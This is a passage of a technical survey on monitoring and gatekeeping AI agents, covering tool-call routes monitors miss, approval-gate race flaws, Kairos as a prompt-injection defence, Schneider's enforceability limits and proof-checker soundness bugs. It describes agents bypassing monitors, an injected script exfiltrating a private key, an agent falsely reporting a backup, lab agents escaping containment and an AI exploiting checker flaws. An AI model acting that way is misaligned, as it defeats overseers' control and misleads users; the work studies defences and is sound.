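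A gateway that handles only remote tool calls checks one of the 15 routes. It checks three if the designer also sends local tool calls through it, and a network filter can block direct connections. Monitors inside the harness check the actions that the harness dispatches, but they miss what a process does after its call has ended. Five routes bypass every arrangement except a kernel-level monitor. That monitor can in principle observe every route except a tool whose effects stay within the harness's own memory, although its coverage of scheduled jobs depends on the deployment.

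A kernel-level monitor, however, has less information about each action than a gateway does. When an agent sends a file, the gateway receives the tool's name, the path and the recipient. The kernel-level monitor records that some process opened a file and connected to an address. It does not record the content, and its records are mixed with those from unrelated programs. Anderson's panel wanted a mechanism that covers every access and also decides each one as the policy prescribes, but for agents, the monitor with the best coverage has the least information for making those decisions.

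Toyoda and colleagues test a real product by running a fixed set of actions and comparing the monitor's records with those of an independent sensor in the kernel. If only the sensor recorded an action, the action bypassed the monitor. Their measurements agreed with their predictions, but the actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the rest depend on the analysis alone. Even so, a developer who publishes such a comparison gives customers more information than one who claims complete mediation. *Metis* (2026) similarly argues that a monitor must report which paths it covers, because an agent may be able to produce the same effect with tools that go through different checks.

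### Discipline, static checking and interception

A monitor can also fail on a path it appears to cover. Many frameworks for building agents include an approval check that pauses the agent until a person accepts or rejects an action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, five of which had such a check. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch of work that had asked for approval. If the agent had started another action in the same step, that action could take effect before the person decided.

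In Khan's experiments with live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It didn't happen on a benchmark of ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw may go unnoticed in everyday use.

Khan's remedy is a gate, a separate program that holds each effect until it has permission to proceed. The gate works only if every tool submits its effects to it. Wu and colleagues have the same reservation about their own scheme. Whether every path leads through the check depends on the deployment, and no specification of the check can guarantee it. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the condition is that the agent has no other way to act. Khan compared several ways to meet this condition.

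| Method | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline in the code: developers wrap each tool in code that asks the gate first | Every wrapped tool | Any tool that a developer forgets to wrap |
| Static checker: a program searches the source code for unwrapped calls | Direct calls to functions on its list | Calls whose target is chosen only at run time, and the insides of third-party libraries |
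| Isolated network: the tool's process can reach only the gate | All network traffic from that process | Files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine |
| Kernel filter on network calls: the kernel refuses every address but the gate's | Connections and messages to other addresses | The same local channels |
| Kernel filter on other system calls | Local channels that the filter's rules include | Local channels that the rules omit, and flaws in the kernel |

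Relying on developers' discipline differs most from interception when somebody makes a mistake. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it works normally but unchecked, and nobody has a reason to notice. Under kernel or network interception, the same tool produces an error the first time it tries to connect to anything, so the developer finds out. A static checker catches some of these mistakes earlier, but Khan claimed only that it makes accidental bypass less likely.

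Khan also tested the interception methods. He reran his tests of five frameworks in an isolated network where only the gate was reachable. The gate worked with all five, and the kernel blocked an outside connection from an unwrapped tool. In another test, the kernel filter stopped an unwrapped tool from using three kinds of local channel that it could use without the filter.

Interception also helps with the trade-off between coverage and information. If the kernel blocks every route except the one to the gate, it doesn't have to interpret the agent's actions, and the gate receives each request in full. This is less convenient for the designer, since every tool that legitimately needs the network or the disk must go through the gate or have an explicit exception.

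The kernel and the gate must still be correct. Khan verified a mathematical model of the gate's decision logic, compared it with the running code over 12 million operations, and found no difference. This is careful testing, as Khan acknowledged, but it falls short of a proof that covers the code, which seL4 has. Anima OS is further from the 1972 standard. Its kernel has about 194,000 lines of source code, similar in size to GCOS III, which Anderson's panel considered far too large to analyse. Moving the gateway into that kernel protects it from the agent only if the kernel has no flaw that the agent can exploit.

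### What three deployed agents enforce

Li and colleagues took a list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as memory limits and audit logs, and looked for the counterpart of each in commercial AI agent products. Only 11 had an equivalent, and 65 had no counterpart. Another 14 had a counterpart that behaved differently enough that the usual reasoning about the mechanism no longer applies. The remaining 26 had counterparts whose protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that did not cover every path.

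Most of these verdicts come from documentation and analysis, so the researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms on three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). They ran thirteen experiments, each in a fresh isolated environment without internet access, and connected all three agents to the same language model. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, to show what the harness would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, the real model made the decisions, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times. They judged the outcome by checking the environment afterwards rather than relying on the agent's report.

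Of the 25 verdicts, 16 held up, seven needed more detail, and two changed from "missing" to "present but weakly protected". Overall, the three agents enforced access rules in individual tools rather than across the agent's whole process, so a rule might not apply to every path to the same effect. None checked the integrity of the saved sessions it resumed. The checks fell short of Anderson's requirements because they were not always invoked and some of the records they relied on were not tamperproof.

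These results apply to particular versions of the products, running without a person present to approve actions. Five identical outcomes in five runs are also weak evidence of how often that outcome occurs. The researchers calculated that they are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent.

One experiment shows that an agent can have a clean record without mediation. Most of the file-writing methods tested didn't check whether they were overwriting a change somebody else had just made. Yet in all 99 valid runs with the real model, the other person's change survived, because the model either reread the file before writing or only added to the end. A different model might not do this, and those methods wouldn't stop it from overwriting the change. In 2026, gaps in containment let agents under test at several laboratories, including Claude models, reach outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving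 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the Claude cases.

### Effects that pass through human readers

An agent can cause harm without making a tool call. Li and colleagues point out that an agent may claim to have run a command that it never ran. Suppose it falsely tells a user that it has backed up her files, and she deletes the originals to free some space. The monitor has no backup call to check, and the user is entitled to delete her own files. No entry in Anderson's table of permissions would prevent the loss, because the table lists what programs may do to files and devices, and the agent did nothing to them.

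A monitor can arguably cover the effects an agent has through what it tells people. Text reaches people through channels that the designer controls, such as a screen or an email service, so a monitor can examine every message before releasing it. Checking every message may be easier than checking every tool call, because messages leave through fewer channels. People also carry out many of their consequential acts through computer systems that can have their own checks. If a storage system blocks deletion until it confirms that a backup exists, the user won't lose her files, whatever the agent tells her. Similarly, banks may require a second signature on large payments, no matter who proposed them.

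A monitor that examines every message still has to decide which ones to release, and it can't do this by looking up an object and a permission. The sentence "the valve is closed" has no effect on a visitor but may lead a technician to open a pipe. Judging it requires knowing whether it is true, who will read it, what that person already believes, and what they will do next. Checks on later actions wouldn't stop the technician either, because the technician opens the pipe by hand.

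The reader in this situation resembles a confused deputy, which capabilities guard against between programs. But a sentence carries no capability to check, and the technician is authorized to open the pipe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* notes a related difficulty, that an agent can change the world without changing the recorded state that the formal checks cover.

A monitor can also include a person who accepts or rejects actions. That person may be relying on the agent's own description of an action, and a misleading description could corrupt the check, so the problem is one of tamperproofing as well as coverage. Khan expressly excluded the quality of the human decision from his gate's guarantees.

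The Air Force relied on security clearances to control what readers did with a document after reading it. Clearances are little help when the reader is honest but the writer is not trusted.

A designer can mediate the release of text and whatever people then do through monitored systems. Readers can also act outside those systems, and no placement of the monitor makes it always invoked for those actions. The designer can reduce such actions by restricting what the AI can say.

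*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes restricting what one AI agent can send to another. The first agent reads untrusted text, and the second chooses actions. The first may send the second only values of certain limited data types, not free text, which could contain instructions that the second would follow. The proposal doesn't cover an AI's answers to people, but a designer could restrict them in the same way.

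Suppose a repair crew asks an AI which of two power lines is switched off, and the AI can answer only "line A", "line B" or "neither". One answer conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. A message of 1,000 characters, using only the 26 letters and the space, can convey up to 1,000 × log₂ 27, or about 4,750 bits. With only three possible answers, the AI has no room to argue, flatter or add an instruction. The designer can work out what the crew would do after each answer, including what would happen if the answer were wrong. The list of answers is short enough for people to check, as Anderson's table was meant to be. Somebody can also test each answer, in this case with a voltage detector.

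The restriction doesn't make the answers true, and a false "line A" could kill a worker if nobody tests the line. It also doesn't limit what a long series of answers can convey, since the maximum grows with every question. The choice of data types matters too, because a single 64-bit number has far more possible values than anyone could review. An AI limited to such answers can't explain its reasoning, draft a letter or write a program, so the method suits narrow advisory jobs like this one much better than general assistants.

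## Rules that cannot be enforced by watching actions alone

Even a monitor that checks every action can't enforce every rule. Some rules depend on what happens after an action, or on what the program would have done in other circumstances, and a monitor that only observes the program's steps can't observe either. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves a limit on monitors whose only remedy is to stop the program. These include security kernels, firewalls and reference monitors, so the limit applies to Anderson's mechanism however small and well protected it is.

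### Runs, prefixes and safety properties

A run is the sequence of steps a program takes, such as reading a file and then sending a message. Some runs never end, because many programs are meant to keep going. A prefix of a run is its first i steps, for some number i. At any moment, a monitor can observe only a prefix, made up of the steps so far and the one the program is about to take.

In formal methods, a safety property is a rule whose violation shows at a definite point in a single run, after which later steps cannot undo it. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if, for every run s that breaks it, there is a number i such that every run starting with the first i steps of s also breaks it.

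"No message after reading a secret file" is a safety property. A monitor can enforce it with only one bit of memory, which it sets when the program reads the file. If the program tries to send a message while the bit is set, the monitor stops it.

The rule "messages must reveal nothing about the secret file" is not a safety property. Suppose an agent reads the file and sends a colleague the word "yes". The message reveals something about the file only if different contents would have led the agent to send something else. The run is the same whether or not that is true, so a monitor that observes only the run can't tell whether the agent broke the rule.

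Schneider's proof starts from the limits of such a monitor. The monitor observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule can't depend on other runs. It also can't predict how the run will continue. If the steps so far, called a prefix, break the rule, the monitor must stop the program even if a later step might repair the damage, because the program could end before that step. Every continuation of a bad prefix must therefore count as bad. Finally, the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every bad run must have a bad prefix. Every bad run therefore has a prefix whose continuations are all bad, which is the definition of a safety property.

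A designer can still enforce the first rule in place of the second, since an agent that sends nothing after reading the file can't reveal its contents in a message. But this also blocks harmless messages, such as a meeting reminder. Schneider pointed out that a stricter rule always protects at least as well as the original, and that the strictest rule forbids every run.

Watching actions alone also can't enforce rules about what must eventually happen. If a customer has paid and the seller hasn't yet delivered, delivery could still come later, so the actions seen so far never prove a violation. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property but may not make it enforceable. The monitor can enforce a deadline counted in program steps by stopping the program before it takes too many, but if the deadline is in seconds, stopping the program doesn't help because time still passes.

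### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop the program. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. They called the mathematical model of such a monitor an edit automaton.

Suppose a program moves money by debiting one account and then crediting another, so the books don't balance between the two steps. A monitor that can only stop the program would have to block every debit. An edit automaton can suppress the debit, let the program continue as if the debit had gone through, and carry out both actions only once the program issues the matching credit.

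Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a class of rules they called renewal properties, provided that a program can check whether a finite run is acceptable and that doing nothing is acceptable. Under a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it has infinitely many acceptable prefixes. The class includes every safety property and also rules about complete transactions, like the one about transfers. It excludes some rules about what must eventually happen. For example, a program that must close every file it opens may obey the rule even if it always opens a new file before closing the last, so that its files are never all closed at once. A monitor waiting for them all to be closed would hold the program's actions forever.

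The method also requires that the monitor can convincingly simulate an action without carrying it out. Ligatti and colleagues gave the example of an email whose reply determines what the program does next. The monitor can't hold the email back until after observing how the program uses the reply, because there will be no reply until the email is sent.

### Kairos: deciding after the consequences appear

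*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to AI agents. Its monitor, Kairos, is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and Kairos checks the file and network operations that cross the machine's boundary, whether they come from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote.

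Suppose a coding agent follows a web guide's instructions to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use such scripts legitimately, so the installation alone doesn't reveal an attack. Kairos writes the script to a copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. Kairos blocks the transmission and discards the script along with the other changes that depend on it.

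Kairos first checks each operation against a written policy and refuses anything that a rule forbids. It releases an operation if the values that control it, such as a recipient's address, come from trusted sources and the destination is cleared for the data. It defers everything else to what Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, which may be a language model or a person. The oracle can release or refuse a deferred operation but can't overturn a refusal by the policy. Kairos can hold a file change, or a request whose reply the agent doesn't need yet. If the agent needs the reply, the oracle has to decide before the request goes out, for the same reason as in the email example.

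Hempel and colleagues make a formal claim they call confinement, which means that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it, and nobody outside ever observes an effect that the monitor refuses. Confinement holds even if the agent is fully hostile and the oracle's decisions are bad, but it assumes that the machine has no other channels to the outside and that the host and the monitor work correctly. They do not guarantee that Kairos releases only the right effects, so they measured whether it does.

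The evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attempted injections, with GPT-4.1 as the agent for every defence. Progent checks tool calls against a policy that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a program before the agent reads any untrusted material. In the strict version of Kairos, the monitor refuses everything it would otherwise defer.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
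|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, strict version | about the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The strict version stops attacks about as well as the full one, but it completes only half as many tasks. Schneider described this drawback of enforcing a stricter rule than the one we want. Holding actions and consulting the oracle together recover the lost tasks, though the experiment doesn't measure how much each contributes.

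AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so these figures measure Kairos's decisions, not the boundary around the virtual machine. On another benchmark, where the attacker rewrote failed injections, 8.8 percent succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4 percent against an undefended agent. Kairos traces data by matching text, so an agent could get a secret past the policy by deliberately encoding it, which would leave only the confinement guarantee as protection.

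### Rules that compare several runs

Holding an action back doesn't help enforce the rule that messages must reveal nothing about a secret, because the monitor still observes only one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a general name for rules of this kind. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. A limit on the average response time across all runs is a hyperproperty, since whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

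Noninterference is the best-known example of a rule that cannot be enforced by watching actions alone. It requires that the commands of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users observe. To check this for one run, we have to know what the other users would have observed without those commands.

Clarkson and Schneider also described a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the second is also a possible run of the first, so the leak cannot be detected from any single run. Removing runs from the first program can turn it into the second, so a monitor that stopped the wrong runs could create a leak. This never happens with a safety property, because removing runs from a system that satisfies one leaves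 a system that still satisfies it.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies these limits to AI agents and argues that their guardrails can't enforce rules that relate one run to another. Even Fides, which tracks where an agent's data came from, doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of action. For example, an agent that reads a medical record and then books an oncologist reveals something about the patient, even if the booking contains no text from the record.

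A defence can get around the limit by running the model a second time and comparing the results. Hempel and colleagues describe one called AttriGuard, which rewords any commands in untrusted text as reports of what somebody said, then reruns the model. If the model no longer proposes the same tool call, AttriGuard blocks it. This roughly doubles the number of tokens the model processes and triples the delay. It also tests only one alternative version of the text, while noninterference has to hold for all of them.

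### Replacing an outcome with a prediction

In guaranteed-safe AI, "safety" covers more than safety properties in the strict sense. The specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues describe may include limits on probabilities, conditions on what would have happened otherwise, and hyperproperties. A gatekeeper that only watched the AI's actions could not enforce all of these.

But Schneider's theorem applies only to mechanisms that have no information beyond the steps they observe. He noted that some information about future steps or alternative runs "gives power to an enforcement mechanism", but left open how much. A world model provides this kind of information.

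In the earlier example, each of the two power lines has a limit of 100 megawatts. The rule "neither line ever carries more than 100 megawatts" is a safety property, since an overload happens at a definite moment. But the overload happens in the line after the AI's setting has gone out, and the gatekeeper cannot stop the current, just as Schneider's monitor cannot stop the clock. With a world model, the designer can replace the rule with "send no setting for which the model predicts more than 100 megawatts on either line". Even a monitor that can only block or allow actions can enforce the new rule, because it can detect a violation when the AI proposes the setting.

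The new rule protects the lines only if the prediction is right, so the model can predict a range to allow for error. Suppose engineers know only that each line will carry between 45 and 55 percent of the total. A setting of 180 megawatts puts at most 99 on either line, so the gatekeeper allows it. A setting of 190 might put 104.5 on one of them, so the gatekeeper blocks it, even though an even split would have put a safe 95 on each. A wider range protects against larger errors but blocks more settings that would have been harmless.

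Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose chance of being wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, and conclude that a plan proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90 percent over 100 steps but only about 37 percent over 1,000.

A world model also lets the gatekeeper check rules that can't be checked from a single run. One overload doesn't show whether the chance of an overload was below one in a million, but the gatekeeper can calculate that chance before the AI acts if the model assigns probabilities to outcomes. To check that an action leaves nobody worse off than doing nothing would, the gatekeeper needs to know what would happen if the AI did nothing, which it can also predict with a model. A model of the grid isn't enough to check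 noninterference, because that rule depends on what the AI would have done with different secrets. The gatekeeper therefore also needs a model of the AI or a way to rerun it.

### Bounding the chance of a leak before acting

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues built a monitor that makes limited predictions of this kind (*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, 2026). When an agent proposes a tool call, the monitor pauses the call and predicts the state the system would be in afterwards. If the policy allows that state, the tool runs and the monitor records the new state. Otherwise the monitor discards the prediction, blocks the call and tells the agent why. In their main example, the state records how likely each file is to contain sensitive data.

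Suppose an agent runs file A through a redaction tool, combines the result with file B, and tries to email the combined file to a supplier. A classifier gives A a 90 percent chance of being sensitive and B a 20 percent chance. The redaction tool fails 10 percent of the time. If these events are independent, A is still sensitive after redaction with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

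But the events may not be independent. The tool may fail on the kind of data that A contains, in which case A stays sensitive with probability 0.1. In the worst case, A and B are never both sensitive, so the probabilities add up to 0.3. If company policy blocks any email with at least a 30 percent chance of a leak, this email is blocked under the worst-case calculation but not under the one that assumes independence.

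To find the exact worst-case probability of a violation, R*, a program must consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. Every probability distribution meets the constraints of this simpler problem, but so do some sets of numbers that match no distribution. The simpler problem's maximum, which the monitor uses as its estimate R*ₛ, therefore can't be lower than the exact value (R* ≤ R*ₛ). If the estimate is within the permitted limit, the true risk is too, provided that the input probabilities are right and an attacker can't influence how often the tools fail.

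The researchers tested the monitor on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 records of agents using tools, with risk limits of 20, 50 and 80 percent. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit. This follows from the theorem, so the rate of unnecessary blocks is more informative. The monitor made none in five of the six tests, and in the sixth, 98.3 percent of its blocks were correct. A method that assumed independence caught only 60 to 70 percent of the violations among the shell commands. The new monitor averaged about 0.2 seconds on the shell commands and 0.3 seconds on the agent records.

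However, the researchers generated the input probabilities at random and left out cases too large for the exact calculation. The tests therefore show that the estimate is close to the exact worst case in small problems, but they don't show that the monitor would prevent real leaks. Over long runs that combine many files, the estimate can climb towards 100 percent even if each file is very unlikely to be sensitive, and the monitor would then block almost everything. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that runtime monitors offer guarantees for only one step or a short horizon.

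The monitor also needs a description of what each tool does to the data. This is easy to write for a command that copies a file, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider it impossible to model in advance the scripts that agents write as they work. Kairos needs no such description because it can run a script on a copy of the user's files and observe the effects. A gatekeeper for a power grid cannot test a setting on a copy of the grid, so it has to rely on a model.

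## Proof-carrying code: a small checker for proofs from an untrusted source

The monitors described so far judge one action at a time. A host computer can instead require, before running a program, a proof that no run will break the rules. Schneider's limit on monitors doesn't apply to this check, because a proof about the program's code covers all its possible runs. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this approach, called proof-carrying code, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The program's supplier has to find the proof, however hard that is, and the host only has to check it. A gatekeeper that requires a certificate from an untrusted AI divides the work in the same way.

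### Publish, prove, check

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) considers an operating-system kernel that lets applications install their own code inside it. Installed code runs fast, but it has the kernel's full access to memory, so one bad instruction could corrupt the whole machine. The kernel could check every memory access as the code runs, but this slows the code down. It could also accept only code with a trusted digital signature, but a signature only shows where the code came from, so signed code can still be unsafe.

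With proof-carrying code, the host first publishes a safety policy, which has three parts. The precondition is what the host guarantees when it starts the program, such as which register will hold the address of the program's data. The axioms are the reasoning steps a proof may use. The verification-condition generator reads a machine-code program and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.

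The producer runs the generator on its program, finds a proof of the resulting formula, and sends the program and proof to the host. The host then runs the generator on the program it received and checks that the proof establishes the formula from this second run. If it does, the host runs the program with no further checks.

Suppose the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag at address a and a data word at address a + 8. An application's code may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Necula and Lee wrote a program of seven instructions that adds one to the data word when the tag allows it. The generator works backwards from the last instruction. At each read it adds the condition that the address is readable, and at each write the condition that the address is writable. At each branch, it records which conditions apply to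 which outcome. The formula amounts to this:

precondition ⇒ readable(a) and readable(a + 8) and (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(a + 8))

The precondition guarantees almost exactly these three things, so the proof is short. Most of it deals with the program adding 8 to an address and later subtracting it. The host checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

If an attacker alters the program on its way to the host, the formula will usually change, and the old proof will no longer be valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee therefore called their packages tamper-proof. Anderson used the word for the checking mechanism, which proof-carrying code doesn't protect. The host must still prevent anyone from altering the checker or the approved program, and it must check every program.

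### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, which are small programs that decide which incoming network messages an application receives. The policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area of memory, and write only to the scratch area. It also required every branch to go forward, so a filter could not run forever. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language.

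| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Program with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times the size of the code. When the proof-finding program needed no help, it took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times as long as checking one. Sometimes a programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic before the program could continue. Necula and Lee called it a toy, but its quality did not affect safety because the host never relied on it. The checker was about five pages of C.

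The filters also ran faster than the alternatives. The standard method at the time interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran, which made it about ten times slower. After 1,200 packets, the TCP filter had saved as much time as checking its proof took. The network that the researchers recorded carried that many packets in little more than a second.

These programs were easy to prove things about because none had a loop. To prove a loop safe, the producer needs an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop, and no general method finds one automatically. Necula and Lee wrote the invariant themselves for a 39-instruction routine with a loop, and the host still checked the proof in 3.6 milliseconds. They considered finding proofs the main obstacle to wider use of the method, and noted that a proof could in principle grow exponentially with the length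 of the program. The large body of proofs that Anthropic reported producing with Claude in 2026 suggests that the obstacle is shrinking, at least for simple properties.

### Removing the generator from the trusted base

The five pages of C did not include the verification-condition generator, which the host must also trust. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, noted that the generator in one later implementation had 23,000 lines of C. A bug in the generator could make the host check a valid proof of the wrong formula. These systems also had built-in rules about data types, such as what a program may do with a pointer to a pair of integers. Their designers had proved such rules sound on paper, often for simplified versions, but no machine had checked the proofs.

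Appel's remedy was to remove the generator and define safety directly in logic. He starts by describing the processor's instructions as relations between states. If r is the contents of the registers and m the contents of memory, each instruction relates a state (r, m) to the next state (r′, m′). An instruction that adds two registers, for example, changes one register and leaves everything else unchanged. The policy then removes the forbidden steps. If a program may read only addresses below 1,000, an instruction that reads address 1,200 has no next state, even though the real processor would carry it out. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

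The producer must now prove this statement from the axioms of logic and arithmetic alone. If the proof uses a rule about data types, the producer must prove that rule as a lemma, and the host's checker verifies it with the rest of the proof. This makes proofs longer and harder to find, but it moves thousands of lines from the host's side, where they have to be right, to the producer's side, where a mistake only gets the proof rejected.

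In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) built the smallest useful checker they could for the Sparc processor and counted everything the host had to trust.

| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| Axioms of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Description of the Sparc's instructions | 1,465 |
| Definition of a safe program | 105 |
| Checker, written in C | 803 |
| Total | 2,668 |

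For comparison, SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system for Java programs, had a trusted base of 36,000 lines, and ordinary systems for running Java had between 50,000 and 200,000. These are all more than ten times the size of the new system's trusted base, though the comparison somewhat favors the new system because it was a prototype that covered only part of the Sparc's instruction set.

Appel and colleagues kept the checker small by making the proofs larger. Proof tools usually let authors omit details that the tool can infer, but the code for inferring them took about 5,000 lines in the tool they used, so their checker requires proofs to include every detail. It uses no software libraries, because an attacker might exploit a bug in one, and it makes only two kinds of request to the operating system. The compiled checker has about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a patient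 person to read and confirm that the compiler translated it correctly. It checked a proof of 287,285 lines in about ten seconds.

Even a trusted base of 2,668 lines may contain a mistake. Appel and colleagues cited a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines, and at that rate their system would have roughly one. They also warned that "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem". The producer must therefore have no say in the axioms or the statement to prove. A single bad axiom can make anything provable, and a badly worded statement can be true of dangerous programs.

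More than half of this trusted base describes how the processor behaves, so it is in effect a small world model. As with seL4, no proof shows that this description matches the chip. Appel and colleagues suggested testing it by turning it into a simulator and comparing the results with those of a real Sparc.

### Proof checkers in 2026

Many researchers now write machine-checked proofs in general-purpose proof assistants such as Isabelle (which seL4's developers used), Rocq (formerly Coq), and Lean. Each has a kernel, unrelated to an operating system's kernel, that does the final check on every proof. The rest of the software helps people find proofs, and in principle its bugs cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one.

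These kernels are larger than the checker for the Sparc. On a Lean forum, van Doorn (2025) put Lean's kernel at about 20,000 lines and said its developers had not tried to minimize its size. He put independent checkers for Lean proofs at 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including some code that isn't needed for checking. The forum question *Coq trusted kernel code size* cites a presentation that gave 18,000 lines and "1 critical bug per year" for Coq. These figures are informal, and people disagree about which code counts as part of a kernel.

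Soundness bugs, which make a checker accept a proof of something false, matter most. In logic, anything follows from a false statement, so one such bug may let an attacker "prove" whatever the host requires. Lean had two in one week of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the 22 July release notes from Lean (2026). To use it, an attacker had to run hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where there were already simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, a tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be meant to deceive.

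The second bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it on 28 July, and the developers released a fix an hour later. The kernel had failed to check part of certain complicated data types. Lean (2026) warned in its 28 July release notes that attackers could exploit this bug even when the host used comparator.

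Lean's developers encourage people to write independent kernels, and a presentation by Lean (2026) lists several, including nanoda, which is written in Rust. A second checker makes an attack harder because, if the two share no code, an attacker must find a flaw in each and write one proof that exploits both. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Kumar's false proof got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda, which had different bugs. nanoda's developers had only just fixed theirs, so a host with the latest version would have rejected the proof.

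A false result can also get through without any flaw in the kernel. Lean has a shortcut that settles a claim by running compiled code and accepting the answer, which adds the compiler and its libraries to the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a tiny bogus proof that Lean accepted because of an error in a function for cutting up strings. The security company found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A host can avoid this kind of failure by refusing proofs that use the shortcut, though this makes checking slower.

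Soundness bugs have done little damage in mathematics, where authors generally want their proofs to be right and can withdraw a mistaken one. Appel and colleagues argued in 2003 that security is different, because an attacker can study the checker and design a proof that exploits its flaws. A gatekeeper faces the same problem if the AI that supplies its certificates is capable and badly motivated, or if training has rewarded it for getting certificates accepted. AI systems can already search for flaws in a checker, as the two Lean discoveries made with their help show. Even a correction within an hour would come too late for a power station that had already acted on a false certificate.

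Researchers can reduce this risk by proving the checker correct. The CakeML project, which developed a programming language with a verified compiler, has produced checkers with proofs that extend down to their machine code. Tan listed the compiler and the code that reads files among the components this removes from the trusted base. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, users must still trust the definition of the problem, the model of the processor and its match with the real one, and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof.

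HOL4 has its own kernel, which must also be trusted. Appel and colleagues had expected that any machine-checked proof about their small checker would depend on a larger trusted base than the checker itself. Such a proof is still worth having because it can reveal mistakes that a human reader would miss, and one well-tested proof assistant can support many specialised checkers.

### A certificate for a small risk

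ARIA's plan for gatekeepers relies on certificates that are easy to check. A certificate can also put an upper limit on a probability, which a gatekeeper needs when it can't rule out failure. For example, a machine might have four states: start, degraded, safe finish and failure. According to the model, it goes from start to a safe finish with probability 0.9 and becomes degraded with probability 0.1. From degraded, it reaches a safe finish with probability 0.98 and fails with probability 0.02.

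The certificate assigns each of the four states a number V, which the AI claims is an upper limit on the probability of failure from that state. The AI submits V(failure) = 1, V(safe finish) = 0, V(degraded) = 0.02 and V(start) = 0.002.

The checker first confirms that no number is negative and that failure has the value 1. For each of the two states that the machine can leave, it then calculates the average value of the next state, weighted by the model's probabilities, and tests that this average is no higher than the state's own value:

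- Degraded: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 ≤ V(degraded)
- Start: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 ≤ V(start)

Both inequalities hold, so the checker accepts. If the AI had claimed 0.01 for the degraded state, the first inequality would have failed. If it had claimed 0.03 for the degraded state and 0.005 for the start state, the checker would have accepted a correct but weaker limit.

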